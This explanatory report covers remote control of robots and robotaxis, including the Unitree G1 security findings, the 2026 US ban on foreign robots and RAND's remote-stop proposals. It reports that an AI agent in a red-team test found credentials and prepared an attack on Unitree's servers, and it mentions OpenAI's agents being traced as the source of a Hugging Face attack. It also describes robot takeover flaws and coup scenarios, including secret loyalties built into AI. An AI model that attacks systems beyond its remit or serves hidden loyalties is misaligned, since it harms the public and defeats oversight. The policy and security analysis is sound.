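Cruise's software pulled a car over after certain collisions to clear the lane, which is sensible after a minor bump but terrible when a person is under the car. In November, Cruise filed a recall for 950 cars with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. A recall is a manufacturer's formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy. Ordinary cars often have to go to a garage for the fix, but Cruise updated its cars' software over the air. The company said that with the new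 software, the car would have stayed where it was.

The DMV had already suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars on 24 October 2023, and two days later Cruise stopped driverless service across the country. One reason the department gave was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It said the company had not initially shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman, while Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. The DMV could stop the driverless cars by suspending the permit, but it relied on Cruise's recordings to decide whether to do so.

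The 2026 permit rules let the DMV immediately suspend cars that are subject to an open federal recall of their driving system, so an operator that is slow to fix a defect may have to park them. Waymo's update after the blackout changed its cars' software remotely, as a recall fix can, though it was not a recall.

California requires manufacturers to prevent driverless cars that individuals own or lease from driving themselves on public roads until the cars have installed the available safety updates. A similar rule for household robots would make it harder for owners to avoid updates by keeping the robots offline, unless they modified the software to skip the check.

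### Why control works better on roads than in homes

Robotaxis suit this kind of regulation for several reasons. A city has only a few operators, so an official can contact all of them in an emergency. The cars use public roads, where the state can require a permit and police can see whether a company is obeying a suspension. Each car has a licence plate, so an officer who sees one block a fire engine can report it without first finding out where its data goes. The operator also has staff who watch the fleet and can collect a stranded car.

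A household robot lacks most of this. It works in private, where police normally need a warrant or permission to enter. It has no licence plate, and its owner doesn't need a permit to use it at home. Its manufacturer may have sold it years ago and have no staff monitoring it, and the owner may have replaced the software. If it stops while holding a pot of soup, the family has to deal with it.

A government could register heavy robots and require their manufacturers to answer emergency calls, though a small company might struggle to staff a line day and night. An equivalent of the road permit would be much harder to create. If California suspends an operator, people can see whether its driverless cars are still on the street, but a banned robot could keep working unseen inside a home for years.

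Robots that work in public are easier to regulate in this way. Companies that run delivery robots need access to pavements, and a city could make that access depend on a working link, a visible number and a promise to clear an area on request. A hospital or airport could set the same conditions on its own premises. A stop order could then work even for a robot that carries its entire model onboard, as long as its operator wanted to keep its permission to work there.

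## Unitree's robots and the US ban: when someone else holds the link

California can make a robotaxi operator obey because the operator wants to keep its permit. The manufacturer of an imported robot may have a similar link to the machine but need nothing more from the government of the country where the robot works. The link gives control to the manufacturer, and perhaps to its own government, while the people around the robot bear the risk.

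In July 2026, the United States barred new models of foreign-made robots from its market, partly because it feared that someone could take control of them remotely. Much of the public evidence on this risk concerns Unitree, a Chinese company that makes humanoid and four-legged robots.

### What a G1 sends to its manufacturer

In 2025, the robot security company Alias Robotics took apart a Unitree G1 humanoid, examined its software and recorded its network traffic. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) reports that the robot connects to two servers within five seconds of starting. Mayoral-Vilches places both servers in China, although the robot's settings list one address for China and a "global" address as the default. He found no request for consent, no notice to users that the robot was transmitting and no setting to turn the transmission off.

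The robot encrypts its messages, but Mayoral-Vilches captured them just before encryption. In a ten-minute recording, the robot sent a status message of about 4.5 kilobytes every five minutes. The messages covered the battery, the position and temperature of the joints, the robot's tilt, and which programs were running. A manufacturer could reasonably use this data for maintenance, but could also use it to work out when a factory is busy.

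The report's summary makes the more serious claim that the robot also transmits sound and images. The researchers found that the G1 records sound continuously and contains software for streaming video to a cloud, so it could send recordings to Unitree. But a shorter paper from the same investigation, *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025), acknowledges that the team's limited inspection could not confirm that it does.

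The amount of data also makes continuous recording through these two connections unlikely. Mayoral-Vilches counted 187,378 bytes to one server and 27,301 to the other in ten minutes, which gives

(187,378 + 27,301) × 8 ÷ 600 ≈ 2,900 bits per second.

A mobile phone call typically uses about four times as much data, and video uses far more. The report also lists transmission rates of 1.03 and 0.39 megabits per second. These may have been brief peaks, because at those rates the robot would have sent more than 100 megabytes, about 500 times what he counted. Some uncertainty remains, because the status messages account for only a small part of the traffic and the figures exclude the robot's voice assistant, which has its own connection.

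Alias told Unitree about the findings before publishing them. In a public statement at the end of September 2025, Unitree acknowledged that users had found security vulnerabilities and said it had completed most of the fixes and would soon send them out. An owner who disconnects a G1 to protect their privacy won't receive those fixes over the air.

### A key that every robot shares

The takeover that researchers have demonstrated works over Bluetooth, not through Unitree's servers. Owners use Bluetooth to set up a G1's Wi-Fi, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the robot doesn't properly check what it receives during this step, so someone within range can take full control of its computer. Encryption should prevent this, but Unitree used the same key in every unit of several models, so anyone who extracts it from one robot can use it on all the others.

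Public vulnerability records list the Bluetooth flaw for both humanoid and four-legged Unitree robots, according to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026). Another record, for the older four-legged Go1, describes something like a backdoor, a hidden way into the system, that could let an outsider watch remotely without logging in. This is closer to what the US government fears, because the outsider doesn't have to be near the robot. The record doesn't establish that Unitree put the backdoor there on purpose.

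Alias also installed its own AI agent on the G1 to test whether the robot could be used to attack Unitree's servers. The agent found poorly protected login credentials and prepared an attack, but the researchers didn't let it go further. A real intruder who used such credentials to get into the update system might be able to reach every connected robot, though nobody has shown that this would work.

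The table applies the four powers of a remote link to Unitree and the G1.

| Power | Evidence that Unitree has it |
|---|---|
| See what the robot is doing | Good for status data, unconfirmed for sound and video |
| Set conditions on its use | None in Alias's work |
| Stop it | No recorded example, though an update could probably disable the robot |
| Change its software | Good, since the robot has an update service that stays connected to Unitree |

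Mayoral-Vilches writes that the update service also receives commands, but he doesn't show Unitree sending any. The evidence therefore gives much more reason to worry about what Unitree could do than about what it has done.

Alias has a commercial interest in alarming its readers, since it develops the kind of AI security software the report recommends. But the report calls the G1's security probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot so far, and grades it B+ in one chapter and B in another. If so, many other manufacturers' robots may be easier to take over.

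An owner can cut Unitree's link to the robot. Mayoral-Vilches recommends blocking the robot's outgoing traffic and keeping it off sensitive networks. The program that controls a G1's movements runs onboard, so the robot should still be able to walk. Few households would know how to block the traffic, and doing so would not fix the Bluetooth flaw.

### The American ban on new models

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must approve most electronic devices before companies can import or sell them in the United States. It also keeps a Covered List of communications equipment that the government considers an unacceptable risk to national security. Equipment on the list can't get new approvals. On 28 July 2026, the FCC added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the list.

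A group of security agencies convened by the White House made the decision, and by law the FCC had to carry it out. The notice, FCC (2026), quotes the agencies' warning that hostile actors could use the data these robots collect to spy on Americans or "to remotely commandeer the robots". The agencies also worried about depending on foreign supply chains.

K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) summarises the incidents the agencies cited. Early in 2026, a security flaw gave outsiders access to thousands of household robots, reportedly as many as 7,000, including their cameras, microphones and maps of people's homes. The agencies also cited the Unitree flaw from September 2025, which could let a compromised robot look for others nearby and perhaps spread the attack to them, and an April 2025 report of a possible backdoor in four-legged robots.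 As the firm describes them, none of these incidents involved a foreign government issuing commands to robots.

The ban applies to a robot that meets all of these conditions:

- It moves over the ground and works at a distance from a human operator.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station.
- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings.
- It has a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second.
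- Software, whether onboard or remote, controls its navigation, perception, data collection or remote operation.

This includes many robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers as well as humanoids. It leaves out cars, drones, medical devices and industrial robots fixed in one place.

Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that a robot counts as foreign unless it is made in the United States and American components account for more than 65% of its total component cost. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Parts from allied countries count as foreign.

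This could be expensive. UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026), relaying Ars Technica, cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that a humanoid's set of actuators, the motor units that move its joints, cost about $22,000 from China in 2025 and $58,000 from elsewhere. If an American company built a humanoid with Chinese actuators and $30,000 of American parts, the American share would be 30 ÷ 52, or 58%, so the robot would count as foreign. Switching to American actuators would solve the legal problem, but if they cost $58,000, the robot's parts would cost $88,000 instead of $52,000.

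A manufacturer can instead ask the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) for a conditional approval. It has to apply by 1 January 2028 and provide figures for planned American hiring, factory space and investment. These requirements show that the government wants to bring manufacturing to the United States as well as keep out insecure robots. A new American factory would create jobs but wouldn't stop a foreign parent company from sending updates to the robots.

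The FCC updated the list on 18 September to reflect conditional approvals for certain robots, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Addition of foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices to the list* (2026). UA.News reports that in October President Trump called imports of foreign industrial robots a threat to national security. Fixed robots may therefore face separate restrictions.

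### Robots already in the country stay connected

The ban restricts imports. It doesn't require anyone to disconnect a robot, inspect a server or check an update. According to a fact sheet (FCC, 2026), owners can keep using their robots, shops can continue to import and sell models the FCC approved earlier, and the ban doesn't affect purchases by the federal government. Federal buildings would presumably interest a foreign intelligence service more than most homes. A defence bill in the House of Representatives may deal with some of this separately, since it targets humanoid robots from foreign adversaries (Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026)).

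If Unitree can misuse its link to the robots already in American homes and laboratories, it can do so as easily after the ban as before. The ban limits the number of new links, and it takes effect slowly as old robots wear out and companies stop making the approved models.

Rules from December 2025 bar manufacturers from modifying equipment on the Covered List, which without an exception would have blocked even security fixes to their existing robots. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows, until at least 1 January 2029, software updates that reduce harm to American consumers. The government has good reason to allow fixes for known flaws, but a manufacturer that can send a fix can also send a harmful update. If the waiver lapses, honest manufacturers will stop sending fixes, but the rules won't deter a manufacturer that intends to sabotage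 its robots.

The ban also depends on where a company builds the robot and buys its parts, not on who can access it afterwards. It covers a robot made in Germany that connects only to a server in the owner's basement, but not one made in Texas from American parts whose planning layer runs on a server in China. According to Axios' *Trump administration bans Chinese hardware with eye on AI race* (2026), the ban will probably hit China hardest in practice.

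Sidley contrasts this with a Commerce Department rule on internet-connected cars, which applies to software and communication hardware with ties to China or Russia. A similar rule for robots would address the stated fear more directly. The government could go further and require every robot to work without its manufacturer's servers, let its owner turn off data collection, and install only updates that an independent laboratory has examined. These measures would also help owners of American robots, which intruders can commandeer too.

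### China controls exports of some robots

China is also restricting the trade. On 30 November 2026, its government announced that exporters will need licences for certain legged robots from 29 December. According to Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026), the rules cover any robot that meets at least one of several criteria, such as weighing at least 80 kilograms with its batteries, moving at 20 kilometres an hour or climbing over an obstacle 30 centimetres high.

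The list also includes radio or satellite communication. If that covers ordinary Wi-Fi, almost every modern four-legged robot will need a licence and the other criteria will be nearly pointless, so the authorities may mean something more specialised. Finished two-legged humanoids appear to be broadly exempt, according to AP's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots*, so the G1 probably won't need a licence.

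China says it imposed the controls because these robots have military uses, such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal. It also has a lot of leverage, with nearly 70% of worldwide sales of four-legged robots, according to Chinese government figures cited by AP. *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) suggests that the rules could signal that China intends to use its dominance of many robotics supply chains. The rules also cover some powerful joints, which foreign manufacturers may need for their own robots.

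A Chinese export licence, like the American ban, governs whether a robot can cross a border. Neither country's rule cuts the manufacturer's link to robots that have already crossed. But the Chinese rules also cover some software for legged robots, including platforms that divide work between a cloud, a nearby server and the robot. A Chinese company might need permission to supply this software abroad, even for a humanoid that it can export freely. It is unclear whether running such a platform in China for a robot in Brazil counts as exporting it, and American lawyers similarly disagree about whether using a hosted model is an export.

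If China treats this as an export, it could use licences to withdraw part of the software from a robot already sold abroad. An owner in Brazil would then be in much the same position as the foreign customers who lost Claude Fable 5 because of the American order in June.

### When the danger is at home

Making all robots domestically wouldn't remove the danger of a central link, because a country's own companies or government can misuse one too. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power because the group would no longer need many people to cooperate. Davidson also discusses the paper in an AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

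Anyone trying to overthrow a government has traditionally needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep things running, and some of them may refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, special forces officers refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. If robots and other AI systems did this work, whoever controlled those systems would not need the consent of soldiers or officials.

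Davidson and his co-authors describe three main dangers. AI systems might be openly loyal to a particular leader. Developers might build secret loyalties into them. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

A forum post, *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, takes up the scenario of an intruder who breaks into many autonomous military systems at once. The intruder wouldn't need to control all of them, because disabling some and seizing others could be enough to turn a constitutional crisis into a successful coup.

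Remote links to robots would make some of these dangers more concrete. Suppose one company has supplied 20,000 security robots to police forces and government buildings, and all of them accept software from the same update server. Three kinds of people could misuse it:

- The company's head could tell a few trusted engineers to add a hidden instruction to a routine update.
- A senior official could order the company to disable the robots that guard parliament and forbid it to tell anyone. The June letter to Anthropic took a model away from every customer within five hours.
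- An intruder could steal the digital key that proves to the robots that an update is genuine.

Nobody could stage a coup with today's humanoids. Mayoral-Vilches described the market for them in 2025 as almost entirely hypothetical, and a few thousand robots that struggle with household chores can't occupy a capital. The argument matters for decisions about robots that police forces and armies may buy later, because changing who controls them will be harder once thousands are in use. Even then, a coup would need more than robots. People could still refuse to work, pay taxes or recognise the new government, unless other AI systems had made their cooperation unnecessary.

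### Signatures, logs, courts and several suppliers

A country could reduce the risk by requiring several people to approve a command to a whole fleet. For instance, the manufacturer, the operator, a regulator, a court and a parliamentary committee could each hold a digital key, and the robots would accept the command only with signatures from any three of the five. If each holder has a 10% chance of misusing or losing their key, and these chances are independent, the probability that at least three keys end up in the wrong hands is

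10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

A single holder would carry a 10% risk. Requiring all five signatures would lower it to 0.001%, but a genuine emergency order would then fail whenever any holder was unavailable. If each holder is unavailable 10% of the time, the order would fail in 41% of emergencies, compared with 0.9% if only three signatures were required.

The chances may not be independent, however. A president who can dismiss the regulator, pack the court and threaten the company effectively holds three keys. The manufacturer could also bypass the rule with an update that removes the signature check, so updates would need the same signatures as commands.

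One person should be able to stop one robot at once, because a bystander whose arm is caught in it can't wait for several people to sign. Only orders that affect many robots should need several signatures. That should include orders to stop, since stopping the robots that guard a parliament could be what the plotters want. The limit on how many robots one person can stop would also have to apply to the total over a given period. Otherwise an intruder could stop the whole fleet one robot at a time.

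Logs instead make secret commands harder to send. The manufacturer would have to enter a digital fingerprint of every update in a public log that several independent organisations copy. Before installing an update, each robot would check that the update's fingerprint was in the log. An official who had the manufacturer send a special version to the robots outside parliament would then leave a trace in the log.

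But someone has to read the log and understand the update. Reviewers can search ordinary program code for a hidden instruction, although they may miss it. They can't reliably find one in an AI model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers. Even OpenAI needed nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. A compulsory waiting period would give reviewers more time, but it would also have left G1 owners exposed to the Bluetooth flaw for longer.

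Courts can order a company to stop misusing its link, and the prospect of prison may deter its managers. But courts are slow, and they depend on other people to carry out their decisions. The lawsuit over Fable 5 ended without a ruling because the government lifted its order first, and a coup might be over in a day. Clear legal limits could still help before any judge is involved, because an engineer who receives a suspicious order is more likely to refuse if they know it is illegal.

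The robots themselves could refuse unlawful orders. Davidson discusses AI systems that are loyal to the law instead of a person, along with the drawbacks of this approach. In a constitutional crisis, both sides usually claim that the law supports them, so the robots would have to decide which president or court to believe. Whoever trains them would strongly influence that decision. Refusal is easier to design for flagrant cases, such as an order to fire on members of parliament.

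A government could also buy its robots from several suppliers. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance per year of losing control of its fleet. With one supplier, there is a 5% chance that someone takes over all the robots. With four equal suppliers, the chance that at least one loses control is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%,

so incidents become more frequent, but each normally affects a quarter of the robots. The chance of losing all four fleets in the same year is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. For preventing a coup this is a good trade, because a quarter of the robots may not be enough to seize power and the rest may be able to resist.

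The calculation assumes that the suppliers fail independently. If all four use the same hosted planner or update software, an intruder who breaks into it may reach every fleet. Unitree's shared key shows that one weakness can affect several robot models, and manufacturers often buy parts and software from the same companies. A government would have to ask each supplier who provides its AI model, cloud and update system before counting the suppliers as separate.

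Robots that run on their owners' computers spread control much further. An intruder would have to break into each factory separately, including the one with 56 robots, unless the factories shared a flaw or an update system. But if the model on all those computers turned out to be dangerous, the government would also have to contact the factories one by one, and some might not answer.

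## Rules that require a remote stop in the machine

A government could require manufacturers to build a receiver for stop signals into each robot. If a model proved dangerous, the government could then stop all the robots that use it without having to telephone each factory. The receiver would act on the motors, so it would work whether the model ran in a data centre, on a server in the next room or inside the robot.

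The American research organisation RAND has proposed requiring something like a remote stop in the machine. The EU's Machinery Regulation has a narrower requirement for some machines, and China is planning mandatory standards for humanoids that could include a similar rule.

### RAND's argument about onboard computers

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues worry in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025) about an attacker who takes over many robots at once and controls them with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. In one of their scenarios, hijacked robots and drones carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while driverless vehicles block the roads that fire engines would use.

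An attack like this needs robots that can do many different things. A hijacked vacuum cleaner can do little damage, whereas a humanoid can open doors and carry a bomb. Vermeer and colleagues therefore borrow the principle of least functionality from cybersecurity, and recommend giving a robot only the sensors, strength and computing power its job requires. They argue that a robot without the hardware to run a very large model onboard is probably less useful to an attacker who has such a model.

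A limit on robots' memory could leave room for today's robot models but not for the largest general ones. A robot with 64 gigabytes of memory could hold DreamZero, but not a trillion-parameter model, even compressed. Like the threshold for cloud customers, the limit would need regular revision.

Limited onboard hardware protects people from an attacker's AI model only if the robot also rejects commands from strangers. Otherwise the attacker could run the model in a data centre and, as a hosted planning layer does, send the robot short commands such as "Carry the box to the tank", which takes up a few dozen bytes. Limited hardware would still make an attack easier to interrupt, because the attacker would need a working link throughout, and a network operator might be able to cut it. Robots that ran the attacker's model onboard could continue without the link.

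### Where RAND's example measures conflict

Vermeer and colleagues list several policies as examples, and say that each would need careful thought before a government adopted it. Five of them concern a robot's connections:

- **A ban on wireless reception**, except from authorised sources. The main exception is an encrypted channel for an authorised human controller or an "overwatch authority".
- **Secure wireless access**, through which authorised people could direct a robot away from danger, much as air traffic controllers direct pilots.
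- **Geofence receivers**, which would respond to radio emitters that tell robots to keep away from a place such as an oil refinery.
- **Safe-shutdown receivers**, which would let a wireless signal put a malfunctioning robot into a safe state.
- **Updates only by wire**, while the robot is at rest at an authorised charging station.

Taken literally, the ban on wireless reception would outlaw most cloud-hosted robots, because a hosted model is neither a human controller nor an overwatch authority. A government could add an exception for signed messages from registered model providers. But anyone who broke into a provider's servers could then send commands the robots would accept as genuine, so the exception would bring back some of the danger the ban was meant to remove.

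The ban also fits badly with a limit on onboard hardware. The hardware limit would push large models out of the robot and into the cloud, and the ban would then stop the robot from using them there. That would leave a robot with a small model made for one job, such as mopping floors. Vermeer and colleagues might be content with that, since they prefer specialised robots to general ones and suggest using narrower AI instead of AGI in robot controllers. But a family could not have a robot that takes the lid off the soup, stirs it and then deals with whatever else comes up.

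The encrypted channel has one authorised controller, but a robot that responds to geofences has to accept signals from every refinery, airport and fire engine with an emitter, and someone could steal or imitate any of those emitters. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that the same receiver could direct a robot to a place where it would shut down. A forged signal could then gather all the robots in a district in one place.

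Wired updates wouldn't interrupt a robot halfway through a task, and they would prevent an intruder from installing software over the air. Robots would also get security fixes regularly, because they have to charge anyway. A humanoid that draws 300 watts from a 2-kilowatt-hour battery has to recharge in less than seven hours, so a busy fleet could have a fix within a day.

However, a cable doesn't protect anyone from a manufacturer's harmful update, because the charging station delivers that too. The rule also doesn't affect hosted models, which a provider can replace on its own servers without updating the robot. And if a fault is dangerous, somebody has to be able to stop the robots in the hours before they recharge.

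### The EU's supervisory function

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is due to apply from January 2027, replacing a directive from 2006. It contains requirements for "autonomous mobile machinery", meaning machines that can travel and work safely without an operator constantly at the controls, such as driverless tractors and pallet trucks.

Such a machine needs a "supervisory function" where this is relevant to its use. The function lets a person at a distance receive information from the machine, including warnings of danger. That person can stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position, but can't use the function to direct its ordinary work. They must be able to see the area where it moves, directly or through something like a camera. If the function isn't active, the machine must not be able to operate autonomously.

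These rules apply wherever the model runs. A regulator of cloud companies would never find the factory with 56 robots and its own server. But if those robots move around the site autonomously, their manufacturer would have to provide a way for somebody to stop them remotely, even if the factory had no connection to the outside world.

The Regulation gives the remote stop function to a "supervisor", defined as the person responsible for supervising the machine. At the factory, this would presumably be an employee. The Regulation doesn't give the police or any other public authority access to the function. An authority that finds a machine unsafe can make the manufacturer correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it, but this takes much longer than a remote stop. If the factory's owner refused to stop the robots, officials would have to go there. California's robotaxi rules also rely on a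 company to act, but they give it a two-minute deadline to redirect its fleet.

The requirement suits a worksite better than a home. A warehouse can keep a trained person on duty, but a family that lets a humanoid tidy the kitchen overnight would have no one awake to supervise it. The manufacturer could have someone supervise from a control room, as robotaxi operators do, but that person would need to see the kitchen through the robot's cameras.

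As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act also required that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. It classed AI as high-risk when the AI served as a safety component of a machine that needed an outside assessment. It's debatable whether a planning model that only picks subtasks would count as a safety component. Even if it did, the people with the button would work for the organisation that uses the system. The state could fine that organisation for lacking a stop, but couldn't operate the stop itself.

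### China's planned standards for humanoids

In December 2026, several news outlets reported that China planned to limit people's emotional attachment to humanoid robots. The rules are at an early stage. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), the notice behind the reports, invites public comments from 3 to 9 December on whether to start work on nine mandatory standards. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) reports that the drafters will have 18 months, so if the ministry approves the projects early in 2027, the drafts should be ready around the middle of 2028.

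One of the nine would be an ethics standard. According to 周 and 张's (2026) summary for the state news agency Xinhua, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, each robot would have a unique code that nobody can alter, and would have to indicate that it is a robot the whole time it is switched on. Users could turn off its emotional mode with one touch. The standard would also set out the responsibilities of developers, manufacturers, operators, regulators and recyclers.

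The summary mentions no remote stop. The one-touch switch is for a user standing next to the robot, and it affects only how the robot talks and behaves towards people. A robot with its emotional mode off could still walk, lift things and crush someone's hand.

One of the other eight standards might still require a stop. ABC Color reports that they cover mechanical and electrical safety, chargers, sensitive data, logging and machine management. A rule on remote stops would fit under mechanical safety or machine management, but nothing published so far indicates that the ministry plans one. People's Daily Online's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that separate guidelines from the science ministry call for safety and controllability "with human oversight". These guidelines aren't a mandatory standard for products.

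N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026) lists three manufacturers, Unitree, UBTECH and AgiBot, among the main drafters of the ethics standard, alongside Peking University and a state standards institute. The manufacturers know best how their robots can respond to a stop command, but they would also have to pay for whatever the standard required.

China has made more progress with identity codes. By May 2026, more than 28,000 humanoids from over 100 companies had one, according to IT之家's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码”* (2026). In November the ministry published draft measures that would extend the codes to all types of robot, including industrial ones. The existing 29-digit code for humanoids has two digits for the country, four for the manufacturer, six for the model and 17 for the individual machine, according to 聯合新聞網's *中國2.8萬台機器人拿到「身分證」 出廠到報廢全鏈條管理*.

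Officials want to use the code to establish who is responsible when a robot causes harm, which is difficult because responsibility can be split among the companies that supply its model, body, chips and infrastructure (MLex, 2026). But a code doesn't by itself give anyone a connection to the robot. *Trung Quốc cấp căn cước robot hình người* (2026), from the Vietnamese news site Soha, reports that manufacturers and operators can follow the condition of a robot's joints and battery in real time through the central system. The Beijing government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) mentions only traceability as the purpose of the identity, so Soha's claim needs better evidence.

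The code would, however, be a convenient address for a stop signal. A message with all 29 digits could stop a single robot, and one with only the manufacturer's and model's digits could stop every robot of that type, for instance if someone found a flaw like the one in Unitree's Bluetooth software. None of these sources reports that China intends to use the codes this way.

### A stop signal on the stairs

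Suppose a humanoid robot in a care home is carrying a woman down a flight of stairs when it receives a stop signal because the manufacturer has discovered a dangerous fault.

Engineers already distinguish between several ways of stopping a machine. The international standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors immediately.
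- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled standstill and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings it to a controlled standstill and leaves the power on.

Cutting the power to a conveyor belt is usually fine, but a two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its balance. Soha points out that one weighing tens of kilograms can fall and seriously injure someone if it loses power. With category 0, the robot would drop the woman or fall on her. With category 2, it would stand on the fifth step and hold her until someone came or the battery ran out. Category 1 works only if the controlled stop includes putting her down somewhere safe before the power is cut.

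The robot therefore needs a ranked set of safe states. It should take the first one that it can still reach, and move down the list if something goes wrong. For this robot, the list might look like this:

| Rank | What the robot does | When it chooses this |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walks to the next landing, sets the woman down, kneels and switches off its motors | It can see the stairs and keep its balance |
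| 2 | Stands still, keeps hold of her and calls for help | It can balance, but can't see well or the way is blocked |
| 3 | Slowly sits down on the steps with her in its arms | Its balance is getting worse or its battery is nearly empty |
| 4 | Tries to land underneath her | It can't avoid falling |

The first option takes 34 seconds if the landing is seven steps away, each step takes two seconds and lowering the woman takes 20. During that time, the robot would seem to be ignoring the order, so it should tell whoever sent the signal which state it has chosen and how long it expects to take.

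Vermeer and colleagues also propose a hierarchy for malfunctioning robots: avoid humans first, then avoid critical infrastructure, then move to a safe-shutdown area and wait for repair. They illustrate it with a robot that wanders into a crowded square and a drone that has nowhere to land. The right hierarchy depends on what the robot is doing when the signal arrives. Theirs makes sense for machines that are near people, but the robot on the stairs is holding someone, and the quickest way to get away from her would be to let go.

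The best response also depends on the reason for the stop. If the robot's vision is faulty, walking to the landing is the most dangerous option in the table. If an intruder has taken over the robot and is using it to carry the woman out of the building, she won't want it to reach the landing either. The sender usually doesn't know that the robot is on the stairs, and the robot isn't given the reason for the stop. A short code in the message could help, such as one telling the robot not to rely on its cameras.

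Something other than the faulty model then has to carry out the stop. On a robot arm bolted to the floor, a relay that cuts the power may be enough, and an engineer can test it thoroughly. On the stairs, the backup has to balance, find the next step and lower a person without hurting her. Software that can do this is probably a trained model itself, and much harder to test than a relay. It may have the same fault as the main model if the same company trained both on the same data. Manufacturers could limit the problem by giving the backup only a few manoeuvres, such as sitting down slowly, and testing each one many times. The backup also has to run onboard, because the fault that prompted the stop may be in the remote model.

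Even a good backup would fail occasionally, which matters when the signal goes to every robot at once. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that China expects to produce more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. Suppose that 100,000 humanoids receive a stop signal while 1% of them are lifting someone, and that the safe stop works 99% of the time:

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10 people dropped.

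Most of these accidents would be avoidable if the order let robots finish their current lift but not begin another. A delay of a few minutes would be acceptable when a company withdraws a model with a suspected fault, but not if an intruder had seized the robots and was using them to attack people. A stop signal should therefore indicate how urgent it is.

### Securing the stop signal

A stop signal that works on every robot would be valuable to criminals and hostile states. A burglar could switch off a building's security robots, and a hostile state could stop delivery vehicles, hospital robots and warehouse machines across a country at the same time. If a government shared the means of sending the signal more widely, the signal would be more useful in an emergency, but a leak would also be more likely.

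Vermeer and colleagues call for encrypted channels, but encryption isn't enough if the robots share a key, as several Unitree models did. Digital signatures avoid this problem. The authority signs each order with a private key it keeps secret. Each robot carries only the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them, so taking a robot apart wouldn't help anyone forge an order.

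The signature shows who sent an order, but an attacker could record a genuine order and broadcast it again a week later. Each order therefore needs a date and an expiry time, and each robot needs a clock that works without a network. Orders also need a limited scope. A police officer's key might stop one robot at close range, while an order for a whole city would need several signatures, for the same reasons as other commands to a fleet. An officer's key will sometimes get stolen, and a robot that has been offline won't have received notice of the theft. If these keys expire every day, the robot will still reject the stolen one within a day.

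A remote stop fails if the signal never reaches the robot. An attacker could jam the radio frequency, or an owner could wrap the antenna in foil. A government could let a robot run only while it keeps receiving permission, like a chip with an expiring licence, so that an owner who blocked the antenna would disable the robot. But jamming, a power cut or a fault at the authority's transmitter would then also stop robots that should be working.

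The EU's rule resembles this second approach, because a machine can't operate autonomously without an active supervisory function. This is reasonable in a warehouse, where staff can fix the connection or fetch the machine. Applied to a whole country, the rule could cause stoppages like those in San Francisco and Wuhan whenever the central service failed. A compromise would combine a permission that lasts for a day with a direct signal for emergencies. An attacker who blocked the signal would then have up to a day before the permission expired, which is long enough to do serious harm.

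The rules also have to settle who may restart a robot. Under the EU's rules, the supervisor can start a machine as well as stop it, which is sensible when the supervisor decided to stop it. If a public authority ordered the stop, the owner shouldn't be able to restart the robot until the authority lifts its order. The authority would have to do that promptly once the danger had passed, and owners would need a way to challenge orders they considered mistaken.

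### Cost and enforcement

Vermeer and colleagues are doubtful about much of their own list. They write that few if any options would restrict robots' abilities in every setting without an economic cost, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. They therefore prefer restrictions that depend on the setting. For instance, a cleaning robot should usually be allowed in an office but not in a military command centre.

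Unlike a limit on strength or computing power, a stop receiver doesn't reduce what the robot can do on an ordinary day. The radio would probably be cheap. The expensive parts would be developing and testing the safe stops, and paying people to issue orders and answer questions about them at any hour.

Enforcement may be the bigger difficulty. Vermeer and colleagues expect that malicious people would build robots that break the rules, and that some respectable companies would follow the wording of the rules but defeat their purpose. A manufacturer might, for example, install a receiver that stops the robot for ten seconds and then lets it carry on. Inspectors would struggle to find the robots that break the rules. If 100 out of 100,000 robots had a disabled receiver, inspectors who checked 1,000 robots at random would find, on average, one of the 100.

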